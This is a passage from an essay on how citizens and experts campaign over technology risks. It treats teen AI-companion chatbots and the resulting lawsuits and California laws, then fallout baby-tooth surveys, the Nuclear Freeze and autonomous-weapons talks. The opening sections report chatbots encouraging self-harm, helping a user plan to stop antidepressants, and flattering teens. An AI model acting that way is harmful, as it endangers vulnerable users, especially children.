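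Meta objected that the later test predated important updates. A second company complained that the testers had ignored its crisis hotlines and parent notifications, according to Education Week (2025). Such tests do go out of date quickly, because companies change their models every few weeks. Testers can address this by repeating them, as Common Sense did with its earlier Meta tests. Its staff were still getting dangerous answers about self-harm the night before they testified to the Senate in September.

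Testers also take a legal risk, because registering as an imaginary 13-year-old probably breaks the site's terms of service. Torney (2025) told senators in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that those terms create serious legal uncertainty for independent research.

Different groups have found similar failures, which makes it less likely that one team's prompts caused them. In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) reported a test of therapy chatbots in which two characters eventually supported a user's wish to come off antidepressants and wrote a plan for reducing the dose. The safeguards weakened as the conversations grew longer, so companies' own short tests may miss the problem.

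Parents can't work out from these findings how likely their own child is to meet such a response. The 669 came from 50 characters, on a site with about 18 million, in conversations with adults who were trying to elicit them. The nearest figure comes from Common Sense Media's survey *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, which could mean anything from a clumsy joke to a sexual advance. A proper estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, and only the companies have those.

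### The parents' testimony

Megan Garcia is a lawyer in Florida whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a romantic partner. That October she sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders back in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Two legal organisations that specialise in harm from technology, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought the case with her. The Center for Humane Technology, a group of critics that includes former industry insiders, advised on how the product worked. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 with the law firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project.

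The lawyers helped the parents describe what had happened in terms that courts and politicians already understood. The lawyers treated the chatbot as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, for which the manufacturer is liable. Character.AI replied that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, but the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept that argument at an early stage.

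On 16 September 2025, both families appeared before a Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). A third parent, "Jane Doe" from Texas, spoke publicly for the first time and said Garcia's example had given her the courage to sue. Her teenage son had begun to cut himself after a Character.AI chatbot told him it felt good, and he was living in a treatment centre.

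The parents had evidence that testers could not produce. Raine had read six months of his son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT and reported that it had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia's lawyers had read the messages her son Sewell wrote in his last minutes, but she still had not seen them because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

Two specialists then argued that the three cases reflected a wider problem. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called them "the tip of the iceberg" and presented the test results. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, explained why teenagers might be especially susceptible. He said puberty makes the brain hypersensitive to approval before the parts that help people stop have matured, and a chatbot approves of nearly everything. He added that teenagers learn empathy and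 compromise from small quarrels, which they don't have with a machine that agrees with them. When Senator Katie Britt asked about the long-term effects, he said researchers desperately needed to do more work because the technology was so new.

Knowledge also went from the parents to the professionals. When Doe took her son to a psychologist, she met the response that a chatbot "isn't real", and she had to ask whether it would matter more if a person had written the messages. Garcia told the senators that she raised the subject with every paediatrician and therapist she ran into, so that they could screen for it. Doe's experience also counted against a standard piece of advice, since she had set limits on screen time, used parental controls and kept her son off social media. (Later evidence on what households can usefully do is a separate matter.)

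Speakers at the hearing got two facts slightly wrong. The survey had found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Torney said in an opening statement that three in four teenagers "are already using" them, and when Senator Dick Durbin asked for the figure again, Torney said "three in four children". Doe testified that Character.AI had pointed to a contract capping its liability at $100. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, soon described this as an offer of $100, Doe agreed, and Durbin repeated it. The errors are small beside what the families described, but an opponent could use either to question the rest of the testimony.

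The senators did not hear from the companies, though Hawley said he had invited them, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI later denied responsibility for Adam's death and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Suicide usually has several causes, and neither a chat log nor a laboratory test can show what would have happened to a particular child without the chatbot. The logs are much better evidence that the product behaved dangerously than that it caused the death, though a legislator may reasonably think dangerous behavior is enough reason to act.

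### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's response is the easiest to link to the parents. Matthew Raine said that, on the day his family sued, the company admitted its systems had flaws and promised improvements within 120 days. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September. At the end of October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which was close to what ParentsTogether and Common Sense had recommended. By then Character.AI also faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, so the tests explain only part of its decision.

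Within two days of the hearing, Hawley demanded documents about chatbots from five companies. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by his office, gives the parents' testimony as a reason. The next month he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Durbin's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies for harm in federal court. He announced it before any of the witnesses had spoken, so their testimony that day didn't prompt it, although he said that families at earlier hearings had united his committee. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, had ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots.

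California moved faster. Garcia spoke in the state capital in April 2025 in support of SB 243, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting talk of self-harm. In the same week, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which Common Sense had sponsored. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original version of that bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, but she narrowed it before it reached Newsom, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

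*Governor Newsom signs social media warning label* (2025), from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, complains that the technology industry supported the bill Newsom did sign and that the bill does too little. *California tech legislation roundup*, by lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, also describes AB 1064 as more substantial than the signed bill. The parents' stories probably made it hard for Newsom to sign neither bill, but he could still choose the one the companies preferred.

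Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. The families' campaign was at most one cause among several. The lawsuits and the loss of its youngest users probably hurt the company, but it also had large computing bills and much richer competitors. In January the company and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame for Sewell's death. The bankruptcy did not close the service. A buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform in early December, and the company says it will keep running. After 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, the company said the buyer would not receive the data of under-18s.

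### Common Sense Media's agreement with OpenAI

Californians can propose a law and put it to a vote if they collect enough signatures. A month after the veto, Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, proposed a measure to restore what AB 1064 had lost. OpenAI answered with a rival measure that, according to CalMatters (2026), mostly repeated existing law. Each side wrote into its measure that whichever got more votes would prevail.

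On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two California ballot initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would have made companies estimate users' ages, stopped them from aiming advertising at children, and given parents more control. It would also have banned chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with a child. Independent auditors would have reported on the risks to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million. In exchange, MEXC reported, Common Sense dropped a proposed ban on mobile phones in schools and, more importantly, a clause that would have let parents and children sue the large AI companies.

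Other child-safety groups were angry about both the deal's contents and how Common Sense had reached it. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 only months earlier, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, one of the groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense. He objected that Steyer had left his allies out of the negotiations with OpenAI. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* covers the case that Bennett's group and Tech Oversight California made in a letter to lawmakers.

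They argued that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it left out emotional distress, which was much of what the parents had described in Washington. They also argued that it would exempt AI companies from stronger protections in existing law. Bennett worried that chatbots would change much sooner than the measure could, because the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to amend it once voters had approved it. The tactics puzzled him too, because campaigners usually open with a stronger demand than they expect to win.

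Common Sense gave a general reply to these points, saying that the measure would be the country's strongest law on children and AI, whether the voters or the legislature passed it. Steyer presented the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them. He also said he would rather have the legislature pass a law, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

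There is a good case for his approach. Newsom had just vetoed the stronger bill, Congress had passed nothing, and OpenAI could have spent heavily to confuse voters with two similarly named measures. A weaker law passed in November might have protected more children than a better one that failed. But the organisation was also supposed to judge OpenAI's product independently. It had published a critical assessment of ChatGPT in late 2025 despite having already worked with OpenAI, so there is no sign that the relationship softened its tests. Still, parents who learned that the two were now campaigning together had to trust that the tests were unaffected.

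The coalition that promoted the measure made this harder. OpenAI was its only funder as of April 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Some people involved had not known this, and the leader of one non-profit described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out, according to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Several groups left the coalition. Wynne's Cumbrian farmers had judged experts partly by whom they worked for, but these groups lent their names before they could make that judgment.

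The sponsors had to collect at least 546,651 signatures, but they put the measure on hold after meeting opponents in February. In March a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw it. By then at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospital admissions, and EPIC (2026) argued that a company in that position should not write its own rules. Nine days after EPIC published this, Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and a third legislator, Buffy Wicks, had a new bill that Common Sense supported. Steyer said in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) that the bill treated his organisation's test results "as the emergency they are".

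The legislature passed the bill, SB 1119, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Its authors named it Adam's Law. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a photograph of her son at the event on 10 September 2026 where Newsom announced the new laws. The law requires age checks, a risk assessment before a company releases a new companion chatbot, and independent audits. Companies must alert a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. *A Victory for Children*, from Steve Padilla's office, also lists liability for flattery and manipulation that isolate a child from family and friends, and a right for families to sue over several kinds of violation.

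California's chatbot law restored the two things critics had missed most in the ballot measure, families' right to sue and protection against emotional harm. OpenAI still supported it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, found it less controversial than the social media law Newsom signed the same day.

Steyer's defenders can argue that the threat of a public vote made OpenAI negotiate, and that it would have struggled to oppose in September what it had partly conceded in January. His critics can argue that the law improved because they rejected his deal. Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI also had its own reasons. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the company had wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all a year earlier, but by 2026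 had decided to help write some of their laws.

The companies' own specialists were also involved. OpenAI says it explained to legislators how current models work and how chatbots differ from social media. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic took part too, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18. Parents' groups had paediatricians and psychologists but nobody who knew the products as well, so legislators would have had to ask the companies whether a safeguard was technically feasible, even though those companies would have to pay for it.

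### A church and two kinds of union campaign

The Vatican has taken advice from the industry more openly. In February 2020 its bioethics body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who had studied engineering, was one of its main advisers on AI. The signatories promised, among other things, that AI systems would be transparent and that someone would always be responsible for them.

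The Church could add a moral vocabulary and an audience that no research institute has. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long doctrinal note on AI. They warned that children who treat chatbots like people may come to see human relationships as transactions, a concern close to the one Prinstein raised in the Senate eight months later. In a passage on autonomous weapons, they also took up some AI researchers' fear of existential risk. More companies and the leaders of other religions have since signed the Rome Call. But it is voluntary and gives nobody the power to inspect or punish companies, so its effect on any product is hard to trace.

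Unions start with more knowledge because their members work with AI systems. In California, the nurses' union and the Service Employees International Union backed AB 1018, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, which would regulate software that makes important decisions about people in areas such as hiring and health care. Consumer Reports and privacy groups also supported it, according to Valleywide Newspaper, and they could supply expertise in product testing and data law that a nurse would not have.

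Opponents could point to the bill's estimated cost to the state, but officials had poor information about this. The state's technology department had reported that no agency used high-risk automated systems, despite evidence to the contrary. Bauer-Kahan said the cost estimates surprised her, since such systems were supposedly rare. Workers are well placed to settle whether these systems are in use, because they can say whether software draws up their shifts or ranks their patients, even if they cannot say how. Legislators postponed the bill in September 2025.

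The same unions pledged to raise AI in their contract negotiations, which parents' groups and churches cannot do. Hollywood's writers had already won AI terms this way in 2023. After they struck for 148 days, studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and to tell writers when material given to them is AI-generated. The writers needed little outside help to draft those terms, which concern credit, pay and disclosure, and they could stop work until the studios agreed.

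## How did scientists and citizens campaign together on nuclear and autonomous weapons?

Parents, churches and unions worked with scientists on nuclear weapons decades before they took up AI. In the 1950s many of them worried about fallout, the radioactive debris from American and Soviet bomb tests. Parents couldn't see or taste it, so they relied on scientists to tell them whether it was in their children's milk.

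### The Committee for Nuclear Information

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling gave a speech against nuclear weapons tests at Washington University in St Louis, Missouri. He and two of the university's scientists, the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner, then drafted a petition to stop the tests, which 9,235 scientists had signed by January 1958. A month after they drafted it, Commoner wrote to Pauling about a different plan. He wanted a local group to give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves", according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014).

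The Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information formed in April 1958. Physicists, biologists and dentists from two local universities joined, as did lay volunteers from civic groups such as the League of Women Voters. They stuffed envelopes, wrote for magazines and gave talks to local clubs. The speakers explained what an isotope is and what nobody knew yet, mainly how fallout affects the body.

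That year the federal Public Health Service reported levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk from five American cities. St Louis had the highest. The agency said that someone who drank such milk for life would receive about a quarter of the safe amount, but many physicists thought there was only weak evidence that any amount was safe.

### Measuring fallout in baby teeth

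Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium. Rain carries it to the ground, grass absorbs it, and cows pass it into their milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in the American diet. The body builds it into bones and teeth, where it emits radiation for decades (half of it decays in about 28 years). Bone gradually replaces its minerals, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it absorbed while forming.

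Harold Rosenthal, a biochemist at Washington University's dental school, explains in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that the concentration of strontium-90 in a baby tooth's crown is a constant multiplied by the concentration in milk, with both measured per gram of calcium. Before birth, the mother's body holds back most of the strontium, so the tooth gets only about 0.18 of the concentration in her diet. The concentration in her diet is about 1.6 times that in milk. After birth, a bottle-fed baby's tooth gets about 0.8 of the concentration in milk. About 32% of a front baby tooth's crown forms before birth and 68% afterwards, so the constant should be 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.64. The value measured in actual teeth was 0.63. A tooth that a child loses at seven is therefore a good record of the strontium-90 in local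 milk around the time the child was born.

In August 1958, Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in Nature an international census of baby teeth. He began by declining to give an opinion on weapons tests. The St Louis committee took up his idea that December. It had to hurry because the teeth children were then losing had formed before the largest tests, and families were throwing them away.

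Louise Reiss, a doctor at the city's health department, directed the survey and wanted 50,000 teeth a year. She met with school superintendents, dentists and librarians and won their support. A committee of women volunteers ran the collection, with forms in schools, libraries and later drugstores. Each child who sent a tooth received a button with the words "I gave my tooth to science". Letters addressed only to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis" reached the office. In spring 1960 the volunteers collected 10,000 teeth in a month, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the time by the Committee for Nuclear Information.

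Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope and telephoned parents for any missing details. Volunteer dentists then recorded the state of the root and any cavities. The work was uneven, and one dentist complained that his boxes arrived with the teeth upside down and the cards bent. The committee sorted the teeth by year and sent pooled samples to a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. The committee eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. The federal government, whose bombs had caused part of the fallout, paid for much of the research, including through a $197,454 grant for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school.

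*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961), published in *Science*, reported on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Reiss found that teeth and bone take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could use teeth instead of bone, which they could get only from autopsies. Children born in 1954 had much more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born in 1951. The study measured exposure and did not investigate whether any child became ill.

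In Rosenthal's later figures, front teeth from children born in 1957 in east Texas and New Orleans had about 23% more strontium-90 than those from St Louis. Californian teeth had about half as much as those from St Louis, though he had only a few samples from either region.

### Facts from scientists, decisions from citizens

Commoner thought scientists should work out how large a hazard is, and citizens should decide what to do about it. According to the magazine Policy Options, in 1966 he called the idea that scientists have a special competence in public affairs "profoundly destructive of the democratic process". Collins and Evans later similarly distinguished the technical and political phases of a decision, but Commoner also thought scientists had a duty to inform the public.

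His principle had practical advantages. In the late 1950s, a scientist who questioned nuclear tests could be suspected of Communist sympathies, but counting strontium atoms was ordinary research. The mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week and schools handed out the forms, support they probably would not have given Pauling's petition.

One objection is that choosing which facts to publicise is already a judgement. The committee measured radioactivity in children but did not try to estimate what the tests added to American security. Few parents would remain neutral about testing after reading that strontium-90 was building up in their children's teeth. Commoner had helped draft a petition against the tests before he founded the group. The Public Health Service had also made a judgement when it compared the milk with a disputed limit.

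Commoner's defenders can reply that a selective fact is easier to check than a recommendation, and that anyone who dislikes the selection can publish other facts. This is a good reply when both sides can afford research, but a weaker one when only one side can, a problem the National Research Council's committee warned about for citizens' groups in general.

The principle also gave parents little help with what to do in the meantime. One parent asked the committee for any results on how strontium-90 was affecting the children, but nobody could provide them. Another wrote that a doctor had recommended freezing milk to halve its strontium-90, but freezing doesn't remove strontium or make it decay faster.

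Kelly Moore's *Disrupting Science* (2007), a sociologist's history of protest among American scientists, argues that activist scientists gradually weakened the authority of science. The St Louis committee shows that this could happen even when scientists stuck to facts. Its speakers admitted what they did not know, and its physicists disputed the government's safe limit, so audiences learned that official science could be wrong. Commoner would presumably have welcomed this, since he wanted citizens to judge for themselves. But people who have learned to doubt a government's scientists may also come to doubt independent ones.

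### Did the survey end atmospheric testing?

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the Appendix, the survey persuaded President Kennedy to sign. Its evidence is that Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, presented the findings at congressional hearings that year, and that their son remembered Kennedy telephoning Reiss at home to discuss them. Kennedy's public remarks about fallout also fit the survey. He warned of children with "cancer in their bones", according to CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022).

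The survey's best-known result can't have influenced Kennedy. Children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, but they did not start losing those teeth until about 1969. Kennedy could have seen only the smaller rise among children born in the early and middle 1950s.

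He had many other reasons to sign. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had poisoned Marshall Islanders and contaminated fish, which caused an international uproar. Adlai Stevenson had made strontium-90 in milk an issue in the 1956 presidential election. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Negotiators had failed to agree on a ban on all tests, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. They settled for banning the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

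The treaty therefore dealt with fallout but let the arms race continue through underground testing. Public fear of fallout may have moved the negotiators, but the dispute over inspections explains the outcome equally well. The survey probably added to the public pressure, and it gave the treaty's supporters in Congress something concrete to cite. The claim that it changed Kennedy's mind rests mostly on a family's memory of one telephone call. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk fell quickly between 1964 and 1967.

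In 2001 Washington University found about 100,000 teeth that nobody had used. According to Medical Xpress (2009), it gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a small non-profit that other researchers had criticised for the methods it used to study teeth from people living near nuclear reactors. Harvard researchers have since worked with the group to trace the donors, who are now mostly in their sixties and seventies.

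Their first large result concerned radioactive waste rather than bomb tests. Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, asked 4,209 donors whether they had ever had cancer and compared the answers with how far each donor had lived as a child from a St Louis creek contaminated by wartime uranium waste. The odds of radiation-sensitive cancers were 1.85 times as high for donors who had lived within a kilometre of the creek as for those who had lived more than 20 kilometres away (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.81). Only 139 people were in the nearest group, and the researchers had addresses but no measurements of radioactivity in these donors' teeth. The families had given the teeth because of fallout and still did not know what it had done to them, but the addresses that volunteers wrote down had helped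 researchers study a danger the volunteers had not been asked about.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign started with Randall Forsberg's demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg was an American defence researcher who had begun as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted their own government to stop, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, Forsberg told them that if they asked both governments to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Forsberg herself was the source for this account in Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

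Forsberg published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of ...", along with the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. Others had suggested a freeze before, including President Johnson in the 1960s. Forsberg's contribution was to cover every stage and both countries in one sentence. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

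A voter could support a nuclear freeze without knowing how many warheads either side had. But the case for a freeze depended on a technical judgement that the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, because otherwise it would preserve one side's lead. Forsberg's paper argued that they were roughly equal. President Reagan disagreed and said a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail".

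Forsberg and a colleague had planned to win over peace groups, then larger organisations, then the general public, before entering elections. Local activists in western Massachusetts did not wait, and put a freeze question on the ballot in November 1980. The campaign's leaders were dismayed, but the freeze won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan the same day. An organiser told WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that the ballot question was "a marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave activists a reason to hold house meetings and buy television advertisements.

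In Vermont, 17 towns considered a nuclear freeze at their annual meetings in 1981. A year later, 159 of 180 town meetings voted for one. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Together with local votes, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. The campaign put its national headquarters in St Louis, partly to avoid looking like a project of East Coast peace groups.

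In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze and 20% opposed it. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 had found 60% in favour, even though 43% of those surveyed had not heard of the Freeze campaign.

Doctors gave the movement much of its authority. Physicians for Social Responsibility was founded in 1961 but had become inactive until Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, helped revive it. Its members described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city and how few of the injured the hospitals could treat. They were competent to speak on these subjects, but had no special knowledge of whether satellites could verify a freeze or whether a freeze would make war less likely. The campaign needed Forsberg and the Union of Concerned Scientists for those questions.

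Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official, kept closer to Commoner's approach. His organisation, Ground Zero, set out to educate the public about nuclear war. In April 1982 it held a week of lectures, films and vigils in 650 communities. White House staff watched Ground Zero closely, and one memo described it as "a force to be reckoned with". Officials evidently thought that educating the public about nuclear war would help the freeze campaign, even if Ground Zero did not call for a freeze.

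### Did the Freeze change policy?

The campaign did not achieve a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican Senate rejected one. The Democrats adopted the proposal in 1984 and lost that year's presidential election badly. Press coverage had already fallen sharply, and by the late 1980s the movement had largely disappeared from public view.

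Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, nevertheless considers the freeze campaign a success. In April 1982, soon after two senators introduced the resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union, it negotiated large reductions with the United States. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and anti-war groups. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons, which was close to what Forsberg had asked for.

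Historians who credit Reagan himself argue that he had always hated nuclear weapons and was looking for a way to abolish them. Maar counters with documents from Reagan's White House. One aide advised adopting "freeze language" because the administration would otherwise fail to win over any significant part of the movement. The national security adviser thought the freeze might be the most important national security "opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

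These memos are good evidence that the campaign changed what the administration said, but weaker evidence that it led to the treaties. Those came several years later, when the movement had faded and Gorbachev also wanted cuts for economic reasons. Wittner's case depends largely on Gorbachev's own account of what influenced him, and Gorbachev had reason to flatter the people he was meeting.

Forsberg had written a demand simple enough for nearly anyone to support, but she had no way to hold politicians to it. Maar argues that politicians used the popularity of the word "freeze" to win elections and then supported weaker versions of it. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, and presented it as his own way to end the nuclear danger. Maar thinks this took away much of the campaign's momentum.

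### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the closest of these cases to AI risk, because it is partly about AI. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with a physicist and two philosophers. Human Rights Watch and other humanitarian organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and Sharkey's committee was a founding member.

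The roboticists explained what machines could not do. Sharkey, for example, argued that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or recognise that a soldier was surrendering. The humanitarian groups knew the laws of war, and some had helped win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. One of them, Article 36, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", which gave diplomats a concept to negotiate over.

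In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The short fictional film shows palm-sized drones using facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to warn that the component technologies already exist. The campaign showed the film to diplomats in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and that nobody would develop a defence against them.

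These messages aren't fully consistent. Sharkey's argument about recognition gets weaker as AI improves. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects on ethical grounds to letting an algorithm decide who dies, and told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology could not fix this. The film is mainly about cheap weapons reaching anyone who wants them. A treaty might stop armies from using such weapons but would do less to stop criminals. The campaign can use all these arguments at once, but a government that answers one of them may claim to have dealt with the problem.

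Most negotiations have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. The Red Cross notes in an advocacy paper that the convention banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. Campaigners have also tried the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In November 2023, 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

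Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that 76 states supported moving to negotiations by early September 2026. During the convention's review conference in November, the campaign announced that 98 states supported a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser standard.

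The conference ended at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and countries will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Russia had objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporters of a treaty, including Brazil and Austria, softened their position in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

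The Swiss chairman called the result a "significant step forward", and one campaigner called it a "nothing burger". The experts now have a deadline and a mandate to draft a text, which gives the chairman's view some support. But the deadline is two years away, and campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. After an earlier failure, Amnesty International UK argued that willing states should negotiate elsewhere, as they had on landmines. Such a treaty could be stronger, but the countries building the most advanced weapons would probably stay out of it.

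### Who controlled the message?

In St Louis, scientists decided what to measure, and volunteers decided how to reach families. They could work together without agreeing about nuclear policy because the committee asked families only for a tooth and a completed form. In the Freeze, Forsberg wrote the message and thousands of local activists spread it, sometimes sooner than she had planned. She accepted less control in return for a far larger movement. PauseAI has chosen a demand similar to the Freeze's, since it wants all countries to pause together.

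Professional staff have had more control over the campaign against killer robots. The campaign wants countries to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest so that people keep meaningful control, which is a more complicated demand than its name suggests. Diplomats can understand that distinction, but it would be hard to put on a ballot. A popular vote would also have limited influence on the talks in Geneva, where a single government can block an agreement that most others want.

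Collecting the baby teeth is the easiest achievement to credit to one group, because nobody would have done it without the committee. The Freeze can take credit for the referendums and much of the change in Reagan's language, but Gorbachev might have sought arms cuts anyway. The campaign against killer robots helped put the subject on the UN's agenda and supplied some of the words diplomats use. It has not yet won a treaty, and no one has shown that it stopped an army from building a weapon.

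## What happened when residents and patients challenged the experts?

Residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, collected evidence that officials had not looked for, whereas in St Louis scientists had decided what to measure. AIDS patients disputed how researchers were testing drugs, and a mother in Flint, Michigan, helped show that official water tests were wrong.

### Woburn: the wells and the telephone survey

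Woburn is an old industrial city of about 36,000 people north of Boston. In 1964 it opened two wells, G and H, which mainly supplied its eastern side. An engineering firm had concluded in 1958 that the groundwater there was "too polluted to be used for a water supply", according to Latowsky's *History of Environmental Contamination in Woburn, MA Public Failures and Citizen Response*. Residents complained for years that the water smelled of bleach and discoloured their clothes.

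Anne Anderson, whose son Jimmy had leukaemia, noticed how many other local children had it. In spring 1979 state officials found the industrial solvent trichloroethylene in the wells at 267 parts per billion (the federal limit is now 5) and closed them. That October, parents met at a church and counted eight children with leukaemia within one square mile. The next year residents formed For a Cleaner Environment (FACE).

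The state health department confirmed in January 1981 that childhood leukaemia was unusually common in Woburn. Doctors had diagnosed 12 cases between 1969 and 1979, compared with the 5.3 expected from national rates, and six of the children lived in one census tract in east Woburn. But the department did not know which homes had received water from the two wells, so it could not say whether the water had caused the illness. Bruce Young, a local clergyman who helped form FACE, recalled officials saying they "didn't have the money or manpower" to do more.

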